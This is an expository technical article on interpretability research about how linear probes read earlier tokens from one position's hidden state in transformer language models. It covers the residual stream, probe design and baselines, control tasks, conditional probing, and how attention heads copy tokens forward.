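# Reading Earlier Tokens from a Single Position in a Transformer

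## What one position's vector contains

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network gives each piece its own vector, a list of numbers with a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and revises this vector layer by layer. At first the vector represents only that piece, but after a few layers it also contains information about the text before it. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have asked how many of the earlier pieces a linear formula can recover from a single vector, at which layers, and whether the answer changes when a model reads in both directions instead of from left to right.

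### Tokens, layers and the update

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and its successor Llama-3-8b has about 128,000. A common word is usually a single token. Rarer words are split into several, often in odd places. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A token's place in the sequence is called its position.

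For each token the model looks up a vector in a table, the embedding matrix. GPT-2, an OpenAI model family on which much of this research rests, then adds a second vector that depends only on the position. The Llama models add no such vector and handle position inside attention instead. From there on every layer does the same thing. It computes two new vectors for each position and adds them to the old one. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, with $t$ for the position and $\ell$ for the layer,

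$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network inside the layer. In most models the MLP works on the sum of the old vector and the attention output; in a few, such as GPT-J, both parts start from the old vector. The sum has the same form either way.

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one head adds at position $t$ as

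$$\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\; h_j^{(\ell-1)}\, W_{OV}$$

The weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ are positive, sum to one, and measure how strongly position $t$ attends to position $j$. The head computes them by comparing the vectors at the two positions. The OV matrix $W_{OV}$, the product of the head's value and output matrices, determines what part of the vector at $j$ ends up in the vector at $t$, and in what form.

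The MLP multiplies one position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It takes no input from any other position, so only attention carries information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) build their experiments on this fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. If a position's vector contains information about an earlier token that can't be inferred from the current token, either an attention head put it there or an MLP computed it from information that an attention head put there.

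In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the running vector its now-standard name, the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. They preferred this name to the older "embedding" partly because they believed that some of the stream's dimensions often hold information about tokens other than the present one. Since layers only add, whatever a layer puts into the stream stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. A hidden state, written $h_t^{(\ell)}$ above, is the value of the stream at one position after one layer.

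### One position in a short sentence

Meng and colleagues used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, completes with "Seattle". The tokenizer splits "Needle" into pieces, and this section examines the position of the last piece, "le", in the opening "The Space Needle is in".

Before the first layer, the vector at "le" is the token's embedding plus the vector for its position in the sentence. Any other text with "le" in the same position has the same vector there, so the vector does not yet depend on "Space". One could still guess the preceding token, because some tokens come before "le" far more often than others. A fair test has to subtract the accuracy of such guesses, so researchers also score their classifiers on the bare embeddings.

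In the first layer, the heads at "le" can copy information from "The", "Space" and the first piece of "Needle". Some heads attend mostly to the previous position. From the second layer on, heads can also get information about earlier tokens indirectly. The vector at the first piece of "Needle" may by then contain information about "Space", so a head that attends to that position can copy information about both tokens to "le".

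Midway through the network, much of the vector at "le" has no counterpart in the text. Meng and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 factual statements. They then reran the noised prompt with a single hidden state restored to its clean value. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and the attention outputs 1.6. Most of the information that mattered to the answer at that token had come from the MLPs, which add associations stored in the weights.

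Geva and colleagues studied the same kind of position by multiplying the hidden state by the model's output matrix, which turns a vector into a score for each vocabulary entry. They then read off the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the listed tokens were words that Wikipedia uses in passages about the subject. So the vector contains information about the earlier tokens and a growing number of facts about what they name. This information gathers at "le" because the model cannot identify the subject sooner. As Feucht and colleagues point out, "Space" might have continued as "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

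At the top of the network, the model multiplies the hidden state at "le" by the output matrix to get probabilities for the next token, here perhaps "is". No layer remains in which other positions could attend to this one, so the hidden state only has to support that prediction. In lower layers, it also has to preserve information that other positions need for their own vectors, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) explain in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. Information about earlier tokens should therefore fade towards the top as the prediction forms, and Voita and colleagues found that it does in left-to-right models. Their models were much smaller than Llama-2-7b, with six layers and 512 dimensions, so the fading may begin at a different layer in Llama-2-7b.

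### Offsets and reading direction

The offset is the distance from the position under study to the token one tries to recover. From "le", offset 0 is "le" itself, −1 is the first piece of "Needle", −2 is "Space", −3 is "The", and +1 is the next token, "is".

The meaning of a positive offset depends on the kind of model. GPT-2 and the Llama models are causal, so each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. The model enforces this by setting the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the hidden state at position $t$ is therefore a function of only tokens 1 to $t$. For example, changing "is in" to "was built in" does not change any hidden state at "le". If a classifier recovers "is" from that vector, it has picked up a prediction of the next token.

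In a bidirectional model such as Google's BERT, each position can also attend to later tokens. BERT is trained to restore hidden or swapped tokens from the words on both sides. A head can therefore copy the actual next token into the vector at "le", in the same way as "Space". A score at offset +1 thus measures prediction in Llama and mostly copying in BERT. The two kinds of model are easier to compare at negative offsets, although BERT's training leads it to keep neighbouring tokens in the vector for a different reason.

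### Why a linear map

Reading a token linearly from a vector $h$ means scoring every token in the vocabulary with a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, $Wh + b$, and picking the token with the highest score. A linear probe is a classifier of this form that researchers train on hidden states without changing the model.

The usual reason for the restriction is that, as Elhage and colleagues observe, every component begins by applying a linear map to the hidden state. An attention head multiplies it by the query, key and value matrices, the MLP by its input matrix, and the model's last step by the output matrix. Before each multiplication, a normalization step centres the vector and divides it by its spread. Apart from that varying scale factor, the normalization can be folded into the matrix that follows. On this view, a token that a linear map can extract is immediately available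 to the next layer.

The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to this reasoning. A linear first step does not make a function linear, and an MLP with thousands of intermediate units can compute complicated functions of its input. The hidden state after a layer is also not a linear function of the hidden states before it. The note concludes that methods which assume linearity must be justified by their results, not by the architecture.

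The objection is right about MLPs. An MLP may well be able to use a token that no linear map recovers, so a failed linear probe does not show that the network can't use the token. The objection applies less to attention, because what a head carries from one position to another is a matrix times the (normalized) vector at the source. Linear readability is therefore direct evidence of what a single head could copy onwards. Another reason to use a linear probe is that it has little capacity to infer features itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, reports the worry that a more complex probe may infer features that the network does not use.

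### Present, readable, used

"Does the vector at 'le' contain 'Space'?" can mean three different things, and the answers come apart.

Saying that a vector contains an earlier token can mean that a different token would have produced a different vector. This is almost always true in left-to-right models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last position. The proof treats the distance between those vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth (real-analytic) that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of probability zero. The first case is impossible because some weights separate the prompts, such as weights that make one head attend almost entirely to the place where the prompts first differ. Random initialization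 therefore avoids the exceptional set with probability one, and ordinary gradient training does not move the weights into it.

A theorem about exact real numbers might not hold on actual hardware, so Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token vectors from 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They counted two vectors as equal if they were within one millionth of each other, and found no equal pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

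Presence in this sense is a weak condition, though. It holds equally for the previous token and for one a thousand positions back, and a gap of 0.001 satisfies it as well as a gap of 100. It also doesn't provide a practical way to recover the token. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, but their algorithm uses the hidden states at all positions. It works forwards, trying candidate tokens at each position until the model reproduces the observed vector. They say recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work.

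One can also ask whether a linear map recovers the token from the vector. The answer varies with depth even for the current token, which one might expect to be the easiest to recover. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for the current token at every layer of several recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no two inputs that produced the same vector in the Gemma 3 models they tested. In that family, then, the vector still determines the token at depths where a linear probe recovers it less accurately.

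What can be read from a vector also depends on the linear map used. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, looked for the token that the model would eventually predict. In two models with 32 billion parameters, a map trained to find that token ranked it first among about 100,000 vocabulary tokens at about 20% of positions after a single layer. The model's own output matrix, applied at the same depth, almost never ranked it first.

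A probe may recover a token from a vector even if the model never uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a representation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats probing as a measure of whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests the difference in transformers that count objects in pictures, using image patches as tokens. In the middle layers, swapping in the vectors of object patches from another picture changed the model's answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe read the count from those patches accurately, but swapping them changed nothing. Counting objects is very different from remembering words, but the results show that neither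 decodability nor causal use implies the other. Establishing that a model uses a token requires an intervention, such as the noise and repair used by Meng and colleagues.

Of the three, only linear readability yields a graded number for every distance and depth. Feucht and colleagues write $p_i^{(\ell)}$ for a probe that takes the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and predicts the token at offset $i$. They trained one for each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b at each offset from −3 to +1. The measure is the share of positions at which a probe ranks the correct token first. Comparing this share across layers at a fixed offset shows where a token at that distance becomes readable and where it becomes less so. The decline from −1 to −2 to −3 and beyond within a single layer shows how far back one vector reaches.

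## How a probe for an earlier token is built and scored

To train a probe for an earlier token, a researcher runs the frozen model over a large sample of text and saves the hidden state at every position after one chosen layer. The researcher then pairs each vector with a label, the token at the chosen offset. The probe turns a vector $h$ into a probability for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

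$$p(v \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)_v = \frac{e^{\,w_v \cdot h + b_v}}{\sum_u e^{\,w_u \cdot h + b_u}}$$

Here $w_v$ is the row of $W$ for token $v$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the correct tokens. The researcher then measures how often the correct token gets the highest probability on unseen text.

Feucht and colleagues trained 170 probes per model to cover five offsets at 34 depths, from the input embeddings to the final output. Training each probe took six to eight hours on a single graphics card. The training text was a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They used another 279,000 tokens to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested the Llama-2-7b probes on 273,000 unseen tokens. With that many test positions, the sampling error is at most about 0.2 percentage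 points, assuming the positions are independent.

The size of the probe is a bigger worry. Hidden states in Llama-2-7b have 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so $W$ contains about 131 million weights. For Llama-3-8b, with its vocabulary of 128,000, the figure is about 525 million. The training sample provides 13 examples per vocabulary entry in the first case and three in the second. Token frequencies are also very uneven, so many entries never occur as a label at all. In plain gradient descent, an example with correct token $y$ moves the row $w_v$ in proportion to

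$$\big(\mathbb{1}[v=y] - p(v \mid h)\big)\,h$$

which raises the score of $v$ on that example only if $v$ is the correct token. Every other example pushes it down. A token that never occurs as a label will therefore almost never come first, however clearly the hidden state marks it. The accuracy of a trained probe is a lower bound on what the best linear map could recover.

Scarce training data could also make one kind of token look harder to recover than another. Feucht and colleagues checked this for the names in their test prompts and found that token sequences from the names and from the surrounding text occurred in the probes' training data at similar rates, with a median of zero for both.

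A probe needs fewer weights if it reuses the model's own embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues' probe for the current token maps the hidden state into the space of the input embeddings and scores the vocabulary there. The map starts as the identity matrix, and a weak penalty discourages it from moving far from there. At a width of 4,096, such a map has about 17 million weights. The probe can also recover tokens that never occurred as labels, because their embeddings already exist. But because the whole vocabulary shares one map, the probe misses any token that the model has re-encoded in a way the map can't undo.

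### Choosing among the tokens of one sentence

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a linear map to send each BERT hidden state close to the input embedding of the token they wanted to recover, measuring closeness by cosine or Euclidean distance. To read out a token, they compared the result with the embeddings of the tokens in the same input, rather than the whole vocabulary, and took the nearest. The 408 inputs were sentence pairs from a paraphrase collection, with 26 to 92 tokens each and 58 on average. They split the data by input, so no input had tokens in both the training and test sets.

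Scores from this readout can't be compared with scores from a probe over the vocabulary. Random choice is right about once in 58 tries here, or 1.7% of the time, but only once in 32,000 over Llama-2-7b's vocabulary. Scores above chance differ too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector narrows the preceding token down to 600 candidates and contains no other information about it. A probe over the vocabulary would then be right once in 600 tries, or 0.2% of the time. If the other 57 tokens of the input were random draws from the vocabulary, only about one of them would be among the 600, so the nearest-neighbour readout would be right about 60% of the time with the same information.

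A probe might also find the earlier token from position alone. BERT's input embedding is the sum of a vector for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to, and Brunner and colleagues used this sum as their target. If a hidden state encoded only its own position, say 17, a map might still produce something close to the position vector for 16. The nearest neighbour could then be the token at position 16, whatever that token is. Brunner and colleagues point to earlier work in which BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, whereas the current token stays identifiable well beyond that. Position therefore probably doesn't explain their results in the upper layers, but it may have helped in the lower ones. A vocabulary-wide probe avoids the problem because its labels contain no positions.

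### What the current token predicts by itself

Random choice is too low a bar in any case, because the current token alone often gives away its predecessor, as "States" does "United". On bare token embeddings, no probe for offset −1 can do better than to name the most common predecessor of each token, which gives an accuracy of

$$\sum_w P(x_t = w)\,\max_v P(x_{t-1} = v \mid x_t = w)$$

The embedding-layer baseline estimates this quantity by training the same probe on the input embeddings. Only the gain over this baseline measures what the vector has acquired from context. A baseline that uses only token frequencies would be weaker. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes of the same form for upcoming tokens and compares them with such a unigram model. This comparison exposes a probe that has learned only to predict common tokens, but it gives full credit for predicting "United" before "States".

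The following accuracies are invented. They illustrate how the baseline can change the reading of a result.

| Probe trained on | Offset −1 | Gain over embeddings | Offset −3 | Gain over embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 20% | – | 6% | – |
| Layer 4 | 80% | 60 points | 30% | 24 points |
| Layer 24 | 20% | 0 points | 12% | 6 points |

At layer 24, raw accuracy is higher for the preceding token than for the one three back, but gain gives evidence of contextual information only for the token three back. The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation, however, and conditional probing, described below, can help explain it.

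Researchers can also limit guessing by choosing the sentences. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) probes each word's vector for information about the other words in sentences of fixed length and form, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". If every noun is equally likely to be the subject, knowing only the word "questioned" doesn't help a probe guess "lawyer".

Some of the pattern across layers may come from the model's architecture rather than its training. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, with random weights. The lower layers held relatively more information about nearby words, and the upper layers relatively more about distant ones. An embedding-layer baseline can't separate this effect from what the model learned. That requires running the same probes on an untrained copy of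 the model.

### Checking that the labels line up

Running the probes on the embedding layer is also an easy way to check for programming errors. A vector there depends only on the current token and perhaps its position, so the probe for offset 0 should be almost perfect, and every other probe should do no better than a guess based on the current token.

*Won't You Be My Neighbor?* reports results that fail this test. It is an unreviewed student project by Chinchinian, Gupta and Vorperian for CS224N, Stanford's course on language processing. They used 10,408 Wikipedia documents to train linear probes on BERT for offsets from −10 to +10. Accuracy at offset −1 was very high in all layers, including the static input embeddings, and higher than at offset 0. Accuracy at offset 0 generally improved between the embeddings and layer 5.

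The labels may be one place off, so that the reported offset −1 is really the current token and the reported 0 is really the next one. This is a likelier explanation than the students' suggestion that attention may favour the immediate predecessor, because attention has not yet run at the embedding layer and a static embedding cannot hold the preceding token. The shift would also explain the rise at offset 0, since BERT's attention brings in information about the next token. It would account for at least part of the large advantage the students found for earlier tokens over later ones, because their offset −4 would be three places back and their +4 five places ahead. They saw no such advantage for −1 over +1 when they compared the vectors directly by cosine similarity, which requires no token labels.

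This kind of error could arise if the saved vectors included the start marker that BERT's tokenizer puts before each text but the list of labels didn't. All of this is inferred from the reported pattern, and the students write that they examined their data-loading code thoroughly and found no bug. They also got similar results from three ways of setting up the probe, which is evidence against a fault in the probe's starting weights but not against one in the labels.

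### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe can still memorize when its labels are correct and its baseline is good. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to measure this capacity. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a bidirectional language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify the word and memorize its tag. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

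A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on real tags may well come from greater capacity. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe's matrix to rank 10, its accuracy fell by 0.2 points on real tags and 7.2 on random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make the nonlinear ones more selective.

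The method does not carry over directly to token recovery. Replacing every label with another token according to a random permutation of the vocabulary would make the control task exactly as easy as the real one, because reordering the rows of $W$ turns a solution of one into a solution of the other. Selectivity would then be zero for every layer. Since a probe might memorize that "United" often precedes "States", a more suitable control would assign an arbitrary token to each *current* token and train the probe to predict it.

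*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the controls to its own problem. It trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce a success when patched in. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so that position still predicts the label as well as before but nothing else does. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. A similar control for earlier tokens would shuffle the preceding-token labels among all occurrences of "States". A probe that did equally well on the shuffled labels would be using only the current token.

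*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe's success on a control task's random labels may come partly from the representation, whereas Hewitt and Liang attribute it to the probe alone. The paper reports that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech. By selectivity, this probe would rank worst of those compared, although another of the paper's tests ranked it best. The objection seems right, since any word-by-word lookup is easier when the word is easy to identify from the vector.

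Hewitt and Liang's linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. They suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer and that the probes there rely on it more. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy would then reflect word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

### Conditioning on the current token

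The same confusion can distort a comparison of layers for an earlier token. In the invented table, the probe at layer 24 scored 20% at offset −1, no better than the embedding probe. It may have been right at the same positions as the embedding probe, for example by guessing "United" from "States". But the current token often becomes harder to read in the middle of a network, which makes such guesses harder too. The correct answers at layer 24 could then come from entirely different positions, where the preceding token is unpredictable and the vector does contain it.

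Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, separate the two cases by giving the baseline to both probes. Let $B$ be the embedding of the current token, $h$ the hidden state, and $[B;h]$ the two vectors joined end to end. Ordinary baselined probing measures

$$\mathrm{Perf}(h) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

and conditional probing measures

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

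where $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same length. The hidden state now only has to supply what the embedding lacks. If the two probes in the example were right at different positions, the joint probe might reach 40%, and the gain would be 20 points instead of none. If they were right at the same positions, it would stay near zero. The cost is a matrix twice as wide, with about 262 million weights for Llama-2-7b.

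Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on linguistic properties. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with twelve layers, plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings decays, while information from context persists into much deeper layers. In ELMo, conditioning reduced the first layer's lead over the second for coarse parts of speech from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa.

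The correction probably matters more when the current token predicts the earlier token well. After a space, many words could have come before, so the correction should be small. Inside a split word or a familiar name, it could be large because the pieces predict one another. Conditioning is therefore most useful for the split words and familiar names that claims about lost token information are based on.

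### Linear probes against the strongest available

Hewitt and Liang regard a probe's extra capacity as a source of error. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view. They define the aim of probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

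which is the reduction in uncertainty about $T$ that comes from knowing $R$. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also reject selectivity as a criterion. A lookup table solves the control task perfectly for every word it contains, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, and they see no reason to penalize memorization when learning words requires so much of it.

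They also point out that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about the representation. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that in a left-to-right model, a perfect probe on the last vector would almost surely recover every earlier token. It would score 100% at all offsets, so its results could not show how far back one vector carries usable information about earlier tokens.

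Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics and conclude that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because the measure allows unlimited work to decode it. They use a quantity that restricts the decoder to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, such as linear maps followed by a softmax:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

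Layers can increase the usable information in this sense by making a property easier to decode, although they can never add mutual information with the text. The choice of probe family is then a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes may reveal whether later parts of a system can easily use the information, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

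Their experiments also show how far trained probes can fall short of the theory, which says that BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a static vector for the word. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep networks for each estimate and kept the best, yet static fastText vectors slightly outperformed BERT in six of eleven languages. They attribute this to finite training data. The same caution applies to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which argues that results from a two-layer MLP set an upper limit for linear probes, because a linear probe is a special case of the MLP. This is true of the best possible probe of each kind, but a trained linear probe can still outperform a trained MLP.

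Linear probes are better for measuring how readability changes with depth and distance, because the strongest conceivable probe would show no change at all. A nonlinear probe is still worth training where the linear one fails. If the nonlinear probe recovers the token from the same vectors, the information is present in a form that a later MLP might decode. If it also fails, the token may be encoded in a way neither probe can decode, or it may be too rare in the training sample for either to learn.

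## How attention brings earlier tokens into a position

At position $t$, an attention head adds a weighted sum of copies, $\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, h_j W_{OV}$. When nearly all the weight falls on one position, the sum is close to that position's term. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on $t-1$ almost everywhere in a text, so it adds roughly $h_{t-1}W_{OV}$.

### What a previous-token head writes

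Consider such a head in the first layer of a Llama model. The vector at $t-1$ is then just the embedding $e_u$ of the token $u$ in that place. The head writes $c_u = e_u W_{OV}$, which is the same vector wherever $u$ is the preceding token. (Normalization rescales the embedding first, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

This copy takes up little of the residual stream. The OV matrix is square and as wide as the stream, but its rank is limited to the head's internal dimension. So each head can read from and write to only a small subspace, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The subspace has 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, and 128 of 4,096 in Llama-2-7b.

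A linear probe can read $u$ from the copy. Give each token $v$ the weights $w_v = c_v$ and the constant $b_v = -\tfrac12\|c_v\|^2$, and suppose for the moment that nothing else in $h_t$ points into the head's subspace. The score of $v$ is then

$$c_u\cdot c_v-\tfrac12\|c_v\|^2=\tfrac12\|c_u\|^2-\tfrac12\|c_u-c_v\|^2$$

which is highest for $v=u$, provided that no two tokens have the same copy. In a trained model, other components do write into the subspace. The probe still picks $u$ as long as their interference is too small to close the gap of $\tfrac12\|c_u-c_v\|^2$ to the nearest rival, a condition that also limits how many copies one vector can hold.

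Several heads often copy information from the same earlier token. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its clearest previous-token head, L1H1 (head 1 in layer 1), puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding position, and most of the other heads in that layer also attend there to some degree. To test whether these heads copy the same information, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads read from and write to. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more. They take this as weak evidence that the heads copy different parts of the preceding token's vector, perhaps because together they can copy more than one head's rank allows. A probe works on the whole residual stream and can combine these parts, so its success at offset −1 is not evidence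 that any single head carries the token.

### Routes to tokens further back

The token two places back can arrive directly, from a head that attends to $t-2$, or in two steps. Suppose that the first two layers each contain a previous-token head, with OV matrices $A$ and $B$. Leaving out the MLPs and normalization, the vector at $t$ after the first layer is

$$h_t^{(1)} = e_t + e_{t-1}A$$

and the second head adds $h_{t-1}^{(1)}B$ to it, which gives

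$$h_t^{(2)} = e_t + e_{t-1}(A+B) + e_{t-2}AB$$

The second head attends only to $t-1$, but the vector there already contains a copy of the token at $t-2$. If $B$ does not read from the directions that $A$ writes to, the product $AB$ is zero and nothing from $t-2$ arrives by this route.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) count such products in attention-only transformers. At each layer, a chain either passes through one head or skips the layer, because the residual stream carries the old vector along. With $H$ heads per layer, there are therefore $(H+1)^\ell$ possible chains through $\ell$ layers. A model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, 12 heads in each of 12 layers, has about 23 trillion.

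With a single head per layer, one can work out where each chain ends. If every head steps back one position, $L$ layers reach $L$ tokens back. If the heads step back 1, 2, 4 and so on, the reach is $1+2+4+\dots+2^{L-1} = 2^L-1$. In "The Space Needle is in", one-step heads need three layers to bring "The" to the position of "le". The doubling scheme needs only two, because the first head copies "The" to the position of "Space" and the second copies both from there to "le". Both schemes have 16 chains in four layers, but these end at only 5 different positions with one-step heads, compared with 16 under the doubling scheme.

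| Tokens back | Chains with four one-step heads | Chains with heads stepping 1, 2, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 15 | 0 | 1 each |

Any attention head can attend directly to any earlier position, and it can select positions by content instead of distance. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2024) describes a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, which belongs to a family of open models that researchers often use for this kind of work. The head is active on words made of several tokens. At the last token of a four-token word, it attends most strongly to the first token, three positions back.

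Copied information also weakens as it passes through a long chain of heads. If every head in a chain put 60% of its attention on the previous position, as L1H1 does, the copy would have a weight of 0.36 after two steps and 0.13 after four, unless the OV matrices amplified it. For this reason alone, tokens further back should be harder to read.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, have evidence that a head that attends one token back carries information about more than that token. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, sequences made of chunks, each containing the same random tokens in one of several orders. They trained linear probes on the output of individual heads, averaged over a chunk, to detect whether the previous chunk had the same order. Head 4 in layer 13 attends one token back throughout,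 yet the probe on its output was right more than 90% of the time. Because all chunks have the same tokens, an average over copies of single tokens would contain little information about their order. Earlier heads probably brought some of that information to the preceding position.

Saanum and colleagues also switched this head off and observed an induction head in the next layer, which attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The induction head still attended mostly to such tokens, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right kind of chunk. They conclude that the one-step head brings in wider context. This is plausible, but the preceding token is itself part of the context that distinguishes the chunks, so losing information about that token alone might have had a similar effect.

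### Mixtures without order

A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ positions adds

$$\frac1n\sum_{j} h_j\, W_{OV}$$

which doesn't change if the tokens swap places. In the first layer of a Llama model, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same sum. A probe could learn from it that "dog", "bites" and "man" occurred nearby, but not which of them was two places back. GPT-2's position vectors don't solve this in the first layer. The sum then contains all the tokens and all the positions, with nothing to link a particular token to a particular position. An MLP could create such a link at each position before a later head copies the result.

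Unequal attention weights only partly help a linear probe identify which token was at which position. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the tokens at −1, −2 and −3, and its copies of different tokens are nearly orthogonal. A linear probe can then rank the tokens by strength and identify the strongest as the one at −1. But the token at −2 has an intermediate strength, which a linear score can't single out without using the statistics of the language.

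Two diffuse heads together can isolate the features of one earlier token, even when neither does so alone. Suppose one head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the tokens at −1 and −2, another gives 0.4 and 0.6, and both copy the same features of a token into separate subspaces. Three times the first copy minus twice the second leaves the token at −1 with weight $1.8-0.8=1$ and the token at −2 with weight $1.2-1.2=0$. Three times the second copy minus twice the first isolates the token at −2. Both operations are linear, so a probe can learn them. The order of the last few tokens may therefore be recoverable even when the attention pattern looks blurred in every head.

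### How a head finds the previous position

To attend to $t-1$, a head needs scores that depend on distance. The heads in GPT-2 Small don't find the previous position by comparing the position vectors in the model's input. Replacing these vectors with averages over groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share a single vector, leaves the model's output almost unchanged. Given a prompt to repeat "apple orange", the model still assigns more than 99% probability to "apple" or a variant of it as the first word, and it switches to "orange" if the words in the prompt are swapped.

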